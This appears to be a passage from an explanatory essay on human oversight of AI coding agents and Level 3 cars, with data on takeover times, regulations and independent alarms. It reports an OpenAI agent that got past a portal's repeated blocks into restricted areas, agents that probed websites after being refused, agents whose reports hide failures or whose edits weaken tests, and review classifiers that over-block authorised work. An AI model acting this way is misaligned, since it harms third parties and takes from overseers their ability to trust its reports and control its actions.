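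Part of the failure came from the second step in the list above. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never checked, and agents often edited a file to get the same effect as a command. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

These figures are a harsh measure of auto mode. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and *SteerBench-Work* notes that blocking may be the defensible choice when permission is unclear. Ji and colleagues also published in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic's improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Nobody gave Ji's tasks to people, who might have done just as badly.

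The planted commands may not resemble real ones either, and this could bias the results in both directions. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company would suffer from a mistake. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot. They should have been easy for the classifier too, because it looks for actions the user never authorised, and nobody had asked for these. Anthropic's March test used 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch what the classifier misses.

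Evidence from real sessions agrees with the planted test but is no more conclusive. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, another AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

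Yan's study suggests that people aren't always bad at approving actions. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones, slightly more than the group with an automatic reviewer. They answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, and each prompt stated the action and its amount or recipient in plain language. An unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognise than a destructive shell command, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, people seem to cope much better when prompts are few, informative and often worth refusing.

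The most serious objection is that a classifier's errors are systematic. Tired engineers make different mistakes at different times, but a classifier with a blind spot has it in every session for every customer. In March, Anthropic found such a pattern. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anyone who gives such loose instructions runs the same risk, and an attacker who finds one such gap can use it repeatedly.

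Classifiers can also err systematically towards caution. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), *SteerBench-Work* found that models reviewing a proposed action block authorised work far more often than they allow unsafe work. This is safer in the short run, but too many false blocks could lead users to go back to switching off every check.

In Anthropic's test, adding a person behind the classifier would have caught few of the commands it missed. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer offers no guarantee, that red-teamers (people and programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) have misled it, and that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

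### Choosing what a person should approve

On this evidence, asking a person to approve every command is a poor safeguard for routine work, and an organisation shouldn't count it as one. A sandbox with narrow allow rules and a classifier would probably stop more harm, and it would free the developers' attention. The doubts about classifiers are strongest for actions whose limits are unclear and whose damage is permanent, so those are worth reserving for a person to approve.

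The actions reserved for approval have to be few enough that the approver can read each request. Five production changes a day at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes, which is a manageable part of an engineer's job. Each request also needs to show what the approver has to judge. Salerno and colleagues recommend making an action's consequences and reversibility clear, and letting users distinguish between refusing one command and rejecting the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. This is good advice, because someone who has approved forty requests without reading them should not be offered a "don't ask again" button.

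## Taking over when the car asks

A Level 3 car asks for help much less often than a coding agent asks for approval, so its user has good reason to take each request seriously. But the user has far less time to answer, and may be reading a newspaper when the alert sounds.

### A takeover from start to finish

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and described the order of events. On a motorway, it would run roughly as follows:

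1. The car detects that it is approaching a limit, such as a stretch of road with no lane markings.
2. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving, perhaps slowing down.
3. The user stops reading or watching a film and looks up.
4. The user works out where the other vehicles are, why the car has asked and what to do.
5. The user puts their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, often while still working out what is going on.
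6. The user steers or brakes, and becomes the driver.
7. The driver settles back into steady driving.

Researchers measure two intervals, both starting at the request. The time budget lasts until the car reaches its limit. The takeover time lasts until the person's first deliberate steering or braking, which researchers usually detect when the wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The difference between the two is the person's margin:

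takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Some studies stop timing earlier, when the person touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject that measure because people take about as long to get ready to drive in an easy situation as in a hard one. The movement is largely a reflex, so its timing is weak evidence of whether the person knows what to do next.

### How quickly people respond

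*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Five of the studies used a real car, and almost all the others used simulators.

The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, to see what made people faster or slower.

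| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
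| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Watching a film on a mounted screen delays drivers' takeover by about a third of a second, while holding a phone delays it by more than a second, presumably because they have to put the phone down. This suggests that a carmaker that expects drivers to do other things would do better to offer them the car's own display, which the car can also switch off when they have to take over.

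Sleepiness is much harder to judge. The estimate for closed eyes comes from very few studies, and closing your eyes in an experiment isn't the same as falling asleep. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness as a factor because many studies lacked data on it. Liang and colleagues separate drowsiness, an inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from monotony and affect someone who isn't sleepy. A quiet hour in a Level 3 car could produce either, so the 1.19 seconds should not reassure anyone about a user who has fallen asleep.

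People also take longer to resume control when they are given more time. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average to resume control. A slow response therefore doesn't always mean that the person couldn't have responded faster.

This matters for the best-known evidence of slow takeovers, Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). Zhang and colleagues report that the 25 earlier studies it reviews gave drivers an average of 6.37 seconds to take over, and that drivers took 2.96. Most of that research had concentrated on urgent situations, so Eriksson and Stanton ran a simulator study of calm ones, such as a planned motorway exit. The 26 participants either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Those reading were slower, and their times varied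 more. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the full range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, at a simulated 70 mph.

The 25.7 seconds shows that designers cannot plan around the average, as Eriksson and Stanton concluded. It doesn't show that the slowest driver would have crashed in an emergency, because nobody in that study was in danger.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, as Liang and colleagues found across the literature. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, for example, people took 3.98 seconds on average to resume control from a Level 3 system, with a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds, but the slowest response took 16.30. Suppose that a car's users have the same average and spread, and that their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a tail of this kind. Then:

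too slow for a 7-second budget: about 7 responses in 100

too slow for a 10-second budget: about 1 response in 100

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes seven seconds as a widely cited time budget that many experiments have adopted. Earlier reviewers summarised by Zhang and colleagues considered anything shorter too little time for a fully distracted driver, and one group thought ten seconds adequate. Even with ten seconds, if 10,000 cars each make one request a week, drivers will answer about 5,000 of the year's 520,000 requests too late.

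These figures may be somewhat pessimistic about real roads. Liang and colleagues cite records from four carmakers in which 1,143 takeovers took an average of 1.14 seconds. But people who test cars for a manufacturer are probably watching the road, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

*Adaptive Time Budgets* proposes that the car should predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer. Liang and colleagues also favour this approach, because they found that takeovers go better when the time budget exceeds the predicted time but worse when it is unnecessarily long. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but it only works if the car knows about the problem early enough. The car could give a driver reading a newspaper extra time before the end of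 a mapped road, but not before a crash that has just happened around the next bend.

### Driving well again

Takeover time ends when the person first steers or brakes, but they may not drive well until much later. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 129-study analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers regain control after automation switches off. They tested experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph and analysed the results of 37. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds or more. In both drives, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in their lane again, and at 70 mph a car travels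 more than a kilometre in that time.

When the automation switched off on a fixed schedule, drivers kept their eyes more steadily on the centre of the road than when the switch-off was unpredictable, and after about ten seconds their steering was more stable. A car that will have to hand over at the next exit could therefore help its user by announcing this a few minutes ahead, as well as sounding an alert at the time.

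A driver who wanders slightly within a lane isn't necessarily in danger, so the 35 to 40 seconds measures steadiness rather than risk. The driver's awareness of the surroundings may matter more. *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests* (Pipkorn et al., 2022), a study of automated driving on public roads, found that people may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a possible threat. A later study by Pipkorn found that drivers' attention to the road took 15 seconds or more to return to normal. During that time, the driver is steering but may not yet have noticed, for example, a motorcycle alongside.

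Even so, Pipkorn's doctoral thesis found that when the request came before the hazard appeared, drivers generally drove and intervened about as well as in a baseline condition, although several looked mainly away from the road just after the request. Pipkorn argues that earlier work had made the effects of automation seem more severe than they are. This conclusion deserves weight because the tests were more realistic than a simulator, but it applies only to requests that leave some time before the hazard. If the hazard is already in view when the request comes, the driver has to do everything from looking up to braking in the seconds that remain.

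How a driver takes control matters in such emergencies. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, gave 30 people in a simulator five seconds to take over at 110 km/h, with two crashed vehicles 150 metres ahead on a bend. Ten people could take control only with the pedals, ten only by steering and ten only by pressing a button. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while people using the button took longest and came closest to a collision. The result is tentative because the groups were small, but it is easy to explain. Pressing the brake takes control and slows the car, whereas pressing a button only takes control. After a button press, a car's log might record a successful handover before the driver had done anything about the hazard.

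In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors responded to 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and also took over 43 times without being asked. They kept scanning the traffic throughout, and the researchers concluded that safe use of such a system requires active monitoring, which blurs the line between Level 2 and Level 3.

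That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system. The study shows how experts behave when they supervise a Level 3 car, not whether someone who trusts the manufacturer and reads can respond safely. If drivers must watch the system to take over safely, the car should not be sold as Level 3.

### What happens if nobody answers

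The time budget becomes a distance once the car's speed is known:

130 km/h ÷ 3.6 ≈ 36 metres per second

36 metres × 10 seconds ≈ 360 metres

The car needs more road if nobody responds and it then has to stop. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in the average takeover time (2.72 s) | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total if nobody answers |
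|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car must identify a limit more than half a kilometre ahead to give the driver ten seconds to take over and still be able to stop by itself in time. It can identify the end of its map that far ahead, but not a load that falls off a lorry 80 metres in front. A Level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself and use takeover requests for limits it can predict and for faults that leave it able to drive a little longer.

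One of the people behind J3016 made the same point in a 2021 interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, an SAE magazine. The interviewee said that handing the driving to the user in an urgent situation "doesn't make sense" and that German law already ruled it out. The vehicle must manage everything safety-critical and time-critical before it turns over control.

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 feature sold in Europe, to check that the driver is available to respond. When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop.

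Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise the regulation's limits. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. This is because a car that stops in the fast lane of a free-flowing motorway endangers everyone behind it, whereas traffic behind a car that stops in a jam is already moving slowly. The regulation does not ban use at night, in rain or in roadworks. Each manufacturer has to state which conditions its system can handle, and the car has to ask for a takeover or stop when conditions go beyond them.

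Countries also have to adopt the regulation into national law before anyone can use such a system on their roads. According to S&P Global, a market analyst, only a few had done so for the higher speeds by April 2026, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz has offered to customers, gives the driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, Good Morning America reported. If the driver hasn't taken over after urgent prompting, the car brakes to a controlled stop and turns on its hazard lights, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. SAE calls this kind of stop "failure mitigation."

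China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, also requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published the standard on 4 August 2026. It also specifies when and how a car must carry out its own risk-reducing strategy. Manufacturers must tell buyers the system's level, its limits and how the user's role changes, using channels such as the car's screen as well as the manual. Inspectors will examine each company's processes and safety file, and an independent laboratory will run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

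Cameras in Level 2 cars check that the driver's eyes are on the road, but a Level 3 user is allowed to look away. A Level 3 monitor instead has to check whether the user is able to take over. It must distinguish someone absorbed in a film from someone dozing in front of it, and perhaps detect a laptop wedged against the steering wheel. Closed eyes and an empty seat are easier to detect. Checking for them can't establish that the person will understand the traffic when they look up, so a car that judges its user available has ruled out little more than some of the worst cases.

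### The dispute over Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 argue first that it saves the user time. Supervising a car for an hour is an hour of work, but a user who only has to be receptive to the car's requests can answer email. "We can start saving them time immediately," Doug Field, who heads electric vehicles, digital and design at Ford, said in a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February 2026. Supporters also say that the car handles urgent events itself, so the user only has to deal with problems that leave some warning.

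Some carmakers have also defended Level 3 as a stage of development. Markus Schäfer, then the chief technology officer of Mercedes-Benz, told Popular Science (*This new Mercedes self-driving system*) that a company has to break through Level 3 to advance to Level 4. Mercedes-Benz had accepted legal liability for what Drive Pilot did while engaged, which was a more convincing sign of confidence than any claim about technology.

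Critics question the handover from car to driver. "A lot can happen in 10 seconds," Daniel Sperling, a professor of civil engineering at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in autonomous driving, told Reuters that a Level 3 system must detect when a person needs to take over, warn them and keep driving until they do. A car that can do all this can already do much of what it needs to drive without them. Smith would prefer Level 4 systems that work in enough conditions to be useful.

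Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the objection most carefully in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*. He thinks ten seconds will not be long enough for complex situations at higher speeds. In his view, a manufacturer could make Level 3 safe in one of these ways:

- It could add driver monitoring that works even though the driver has no part in the driving. Koopman expects this to be harder than at Level 2, because the person has even less to do.
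- It could confine the car to conditions where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and make sure the car always stops there if it can do no better. Slow traffic jams are the obvious case, though a car that hits the one in front at 60 km/h because its driver missed a ten-second deadline has still failed.
- It could make the car reach a safe state whatever goes wrong, with or without the driver. Under SAE's definitions, that car is Level 4.

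Critics base their neatest argument on the last of these. They say that if the car cannot keep the user safe when the user does not respond to a request to take over, Level 3 is unsafe. If it can, the Level 3 label is wrong and the user need not be ready at all.

The argument is strong against a car that meets only J3016's definition, though it leaves out cars that can usually handle an unanswered request but sometimes can't. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 520,000 yearly requests, the car can get itself off the road 98 times in 100. The other two times it stops in a live lane, perhaps because it is on a bridge with no shoulder.

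with nobody to take over: 520,000 × 2% = 10,400 stops in a live lane

with a user who answers in time 99 times in 100: 520,000 × 1% × 2% = 104

A user who is only fairly reliable still makes dangerous stops a hundred times rarer, and the car protects the user from most of their own lapses. Neither would be good enough alone, and SAE's definition of Level 3 fits this arrangement well.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that users fail to answer independently of when the car fails to find a shoulder, though heavy traffic could make both more likely. It also counts every answered request as a success, when some of those 99 people will drive badly for the first half minute after taking the wheel. A company that wants to rely on this argument needs to measure how often its car copes alone, how often its customers respond in time, and how well they then drive. It needs the first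 measurement to know whether the user is a backup or the only safeguard.

Level 4 doesn't remove every danger either. Koopman points out that a car could qualify as Level 4 by pulling over every kilometre and waiting for someone to drive it back up to speed. He also notes that a car in the breakdown lane with a sleeping occupant isn't necessarily safe.

### Which carmakers are offering it

The first companies to sell Level 3 in Europe have been retreating from it, mainly for commercial reasons.

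| Company | System | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, sold in Germany and the United States | Halted the programme; plans an upgraded version in a few years |
| BMW | Personal Pilot, in the 7 Series | Is dropping it from this year's revised model |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive | Shelved it in 2025 |
| Ford | Eyes-off driving on affordable electric models | Plans to launch from 2028 |
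| General Motors | Eyes-off motorway driving, first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ | Plans to launch in 2028 |

According to S&P Global, early customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for German systems that initially worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but drivers could still use the system only in certain conditions and places. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was not high enough to make Level 3 profitable.

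Development costs make this worse. Reuters reported that a McKinsey industry survey put the cost of a Level 3 system for motorways at up to $1.5 billion, about double that of a Level 2 system that can also handle city streets. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Reuters that carmakers and customers who tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Paul Thomas, head of the supplier Bosch's North American business, doubted that Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

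None of this is evidence that Level 3 is unsafe. The first systems saved owners very little time because they could read only in slow jams on certain roads in good weather, and few people will pay thousands of euros for that. A system that worked at 130 km/h on most motorways would be a fairer test of demand and a much harder test of the handover.

The withdrawals change what customers have to do. BMW's newer system steers without hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and the driver confirms lane changes with a glance. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. Someone who could have read messages in a traffic jam with a Level 3 system now has to supervise the car, at speeds that can be more than twice as high. Drivers on the Volvo test track often failed at that supervision. S&P Global expects sales of Level 2 systems like BMW's to grow much faster than sales of Level 3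 systems until at least 2030.

China is moving the other way. 蔺 reports that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025, the first in December, according to Reuters. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027. But Chinese buyers may get less than they would expect from Level 3. S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, so drivers must hold the wheel and cannot type.

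*Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors will extend eyes-off driving from the expensive electric Escalade IQ to its best-selling petrol pickups and SUVs. GM's test vehicles have covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months, and they carry duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems. But GM presents its plans differently from other carmakers. Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer, told an audience in New York in October 2026 that "we are not developing L3 autonomy". He argued that SAE's numbers make the levels look like a continuous scale, when there is a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't. He said GM means to skip that gap with a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

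A Level 3 car also operates without continuous supervision, so this description doesn't establish that GM's car will be anything more. According to reports at the original announcement in 2025, a person would still have to handle motorway exits and complicated city streets. Whether the Escalade goes beyond Level 3 depends on what it does when it reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat doesn't respond. If it always brings itself to a safe stop, GM can fairly call its owner a passenger. If it only usually does, the owner is a fallback-ready user, and GM has to tell them so.

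## Noticing a failure that triggers no alert

A takeover request can warn only of trouble the car has detected. A Level 3 user also has to respond to evident failures, which may trigger no alert. Owners could easily overlook this part of the duty because they learn to expect alerts.

### What SAE expects a person to feel

SAE International's main example of the duty is a tyre blow-out. A Level 3 car is driving itself in stop-and-go traffic when its left front tyre bursts, pulling it hard to the left. The user feels the pull, takes over and moves the car onto the shoulder. SAE calls the pull a "kinesthetic cue", meaning one felt through movement, so even a user who is reading can notice it. They can notice the lurch from a broken suspension part in the same way.

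The user's duty to notice failures does not cover those that are not apparent. In SAE's example, the glass falls out of the left door mirror on a free-flowing motorway, and SAE does not expect even a receptive user to notice. The missing glass does not make the system drive any worse.

These examples imply a test. The failure must affect the driving, and its sign must reach someone who isn't looking for it. A user who notices rattling trim can ignore it because it doesn't affect the driving. A fault that affects the driving but gives the user no sign is much more dangerous, because the user has no reason to look up. The table applies the test to SAE's cases and to some harder ones.

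| Failure | Would someone who isn't looking notice? | Does it affect the driving? | Is it evident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre blow-out | Yes, from the pull | Yes | Yes |
| Broken suspension part | Usually, from a lurch | Yes | Yes, if the car lurches |
| Missing mirror glass | No | No | No |
| Blow-out while the user watches a film | Probably, though they may not know what it means | Yes | Yes, but the response may be slow |
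| Scraping noise from a loose part while the user wears headphones | Perhaps not | Possibly | Not to this user |
| Brake fault that grows slowly | Not at first | Yes | Only once the pull is strong |
| Blow-out in a car whose user is at a desk elsewhere | No | Yes | Only if equipment relays it |

The slow brake fault is the most troubling case in the table. In SAE's example, a faulty brake caliper (the clamp that presses the pads) makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes. At Level 2, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and corrects it. At Level 4, the system recognises the drift, corrects it and drives on at reduced capability until it can stop safely. SAE gives no Level 3 example. A Level 3 system would probably steer against a slight pull as it steers against a side wind, so the user would feel little of it. The better the system corrects the pull, the longer the fault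 stays hidden, and the user may not feel the pull until it is too strong for the system to correct.

SAE allows the fallback-ready user to be outside the vehicle if they can be receptive to evident failures as well as requests. Someone at a desk can't feel the car pull after a tire blow-out, so engineers have to create a cue from sensor readings. But a car that can detect a blow-out well enough to sound a buzzer at that desk could just as easily issue a takeover request.

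### Doubts about whether people can respond

Whether a failure is evident depends on who is in the seat. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman describes seeing people drive with smoke pouring from the engine, or on a completely flat tyre, without realising it. Those people were driving the car themselves, and someone absorbed in a film is likely to do worse. Even when a failure is evident, the user may get no warning or extra time to respond. If a wheel comes off in fast rush-hour traffic, Koopman expects the car to hit the nearest vehicle before the user has grabbed the steering wheel and worked out what is happening.

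The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales raised the same objection in a 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. They pointed out that fully engaged drivers often handle blow-outs badly, because they panic and brake hard, and that 612 people died in incidents involving blow-outs in the United States in 2019. That figure doesn't show how many drivers coped, but someone who looks up from a newspaper seems unlikely to do better than a driver who was already steering. The commissions thought the system was better placed to deal with a blow-out.

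They compared what different authorities wanted the user to notice without a request:

| Authority | What the user should respond to without a request |
|---|---|
| SAE | Evident vehicle failures |
| Germany | "Obvious circumstances" showing that the conditions for using the system no longer hold |
| France | Traffic officers and emergency vehicles |
| Australia's National Transport Commission (recommendation) | Mechanical failure and emergency vehicles |
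| The two law commissions (recommendation) | Nothing |

The French and Australian rules cover events outside the car as well as broken parts. Someone who isn't looking can still hear a siren, unless they are deaf or playing loud music. Germany's "obvious circumstances" rule is harder to defend. When the upper house of the German parliament considered the law, the examples included important road signs and bad weather. A user who is answering email won't see a sign, or notice that the car has failed to follow it.

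The commissions suspected that such lists might be based on what the system cannot do rather than on what an inattentive person can do, and that companies could use them to blame users for the system's failures. Most of the people and organisations they consulted agreed that users should have to respond only to a request. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a British industry body, objected that a user ought to react to a small fire inside the car. The commissions accepted this but replied that dealing with a fire isn't driving, so passengers should react to it too.

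The commissions recommended that regulators approve a car as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds only to clear and timely requests. The car need not cope with something as rare as a meteor strike, but if it can't handle something fairly common, such as a flood, it must recognise the problem and ask for help. The commissions noted that this is stricter than SAE's Level 3, though it still lets a company rely on the user to answer requests.

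Carmakers can reasonably tell customers to take over if a tyre bursts, since some will manage it, but a safety case shouldn't depend on their doing so. To avoid that dependence, Koopman proposes that the car detect every vehicle failure that affects driving and respond with at least a controlled stop. Mudunuri and Jayakumar (2025) argue in *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 Level 3 System* that a Level 3 car must be able to keep driving through safety-critical failures until the driver takes over or the car reaches a safe state.

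### When the car misreads the road

A Level 3 car can also fail when all its parts are working. Suppose its software mistakes a stationary lorry for a sign above the road. The system detects no problem, so it issues no request. The car holds its speed, so the user feels nothing unusual before the collision. Even a user who happened to look up would need to see the lorry early, because at 95 km/h, someone who took the average takeover time and then braked firmly would need about 160 metres to stop.

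A Level 3 driver has no duty to notice objects the system misses unless the system has a fault. Koopman calls the contrary belief a common misconception. The duty to respond to evident failures doesn't apply either when the system misses an object without a fault.

SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. In one of its examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car detects this, slows down and asks the user to take over. If the radar works but the software misinterprets its signal, nothing triggers that response. SAE also counts undiagnosed automation errors among the events that someone has to detect and respond to as part of driving. At Level 3 that job falls to the system, so it has to catch errors it has, by definition, failed to diagnose.

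The rejection of "Level 2-Plus" in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering means a company can't call a car Level 3 and quietly leave perception errors to the user. But this doesn't protect someone who buys a car labelled Level 3 that occasionally fails to detect a lorry. Only the manufacturer can protect that person, by finding out before sale how often the car makes perception errors and what happens when it does.

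Backup parts solve only some of this problem. A second computer can take over when the first one fails, but if both run the same software, both may misread the lorry. A different kind of sensor is more useful because its readings may conflict with the first sensor's. The car can detect the conflict without determining which sensor is right, and then slow down or request help.

### Agent failures that people notice anyway

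The same test works for software agents if "affects the driving" becomes "affects the work". People who aren't watching the agent will still notice some failures. If an agent takes a shop's website offline, customers will probably complain within minutes. If it deletes a shared folder, a colleague will notice the next time they open it, which could be that afternoon or a year later. If computing costs jump, someone will find out immediately if the company has set a spending alert, and otherwise when the bill arrives.

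Evident failures tend to come later with an agent than with a car. A car's user can notice a burst tyre before a crash, whereas a website outage is already the harm the person was there to prevent. Someone who responds only to evident failures can therefore limit the damage an agent does, but often can't prevent it.

Other failures give no cue. Suppose an agent runs a company's nightly backup and reports success, but the disk is full and the copy is empty. Everything keeps working until somebody needs the backup. The false report is worse than no report because it gives people a reason not to check. Mitchell and colleagues cited research in which agents' reports concealed failures, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

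An agent can also enter a system it has no permission to use. The person who assigned the task may get a correct answer on time, while the harm falls on an organisation that doesn't know the agent exists.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had given the agent a research task about public spending on medicines. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent tried other methods until it reached areas closed to the public. It also wrote files to an internal server. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI told reporters it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according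 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion at the time, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days nobody seems to have known, and for the other 30 OpenAI knew but the government didn't. A better alarm could have shortened only the first period, because the second depended on when OpenAI decided to tell the government.

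Diario TI reports that outside researchers at Transluce later identified three more suspicious episodes from May and June, in which agents looked for weaknesses in websites after failing to get information by normal means. The researchers found no evidence that any attempt to exploit a weakness had succeeded, and they directly linked only two of the episodes to OpenAI's agents. In one of the two, the agent retrieved a public file from a pre-production server after the main site had blocked the download.

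The portal's repeated refusals were a warning sign that a person reading the agent's activity log might have recognised. But the log could not alert anyone who wasn't reading it, so the intrusion was not an evident failure for the people at OpenAI.

### Independent alarms

An independent alarm checks the effects of an agent's work without relying on the agent's account of that work, and the agent cannot change the alarm. It reveals a silent failure by alerting someone who is doing something else.

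| Silent failure | Independent check | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a backup that it didn't make | A separate program tries to restore one file every morning | A message when the restore fails |
| The agent weakens a test so that its code passes | A second copy of the tests, which the agent cannot edit, runs on the finished code | A list of the tests that fail |
| The agent deletes the wrong customer records | The database compares its record count with the previous day's | A page when the count drops sharply |
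| The agent enters another organisation's system | The network logs its connections and looks for repeated refusals followed by access | A page, with the agent paused |

The alarm has to be selective, or people will start to ignore it just as they ignore permission prompts. Suppose that a company runs an agent 60,000 times a month and that one run involves a break-in. An alarm that sounds whenever a website refuses a request might go off in 1% of the harmless runs. One that sounds only when several refusals are followed by access might go off in 0.01% of them. If both catch the break-in:

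any refusal: 600 false alarms for 1 real one

several refusals, then access: 6 false alarms for 1 real one

A person can properly investigate seven alerts a month. The narrower alarm will miss an agent that gets in on its first attempt, so the company should also limit which addresses the agent can contact.

Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm stops working applies to all four checks in the table, because a broken alarm and a well-behaved agent both produce no messages. The company can have someone trigger each alarm, perhaps once a month, to confirm that the message arrives.

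Each alarm also needs a named person to receive it and a rule about whom that person must tell. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, according to TechRadar. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. A company whose agents use other people's websites should decide in advance who will contact the site's owner, and how soon.

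## Deciding when an agent should ask a person

Independent alarms catch problems that an agent doesn't report. For everything else, a person who isn't watching depends on the agent to ask, and how much they can stop depends on two shares:

share of errors stopped = share the agent asks about × share of those the person catches

If an agent asks about four of its ten serious errors and the person catches half of those, eight errors go through. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only four. When people oversee an agent only by answering its questions, its judgement about when to ask therefore limits how many errors they can stop.

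### Four common triggers

Designers typically make an agent ask in one or more of these situations:

| Trigger | Example | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|
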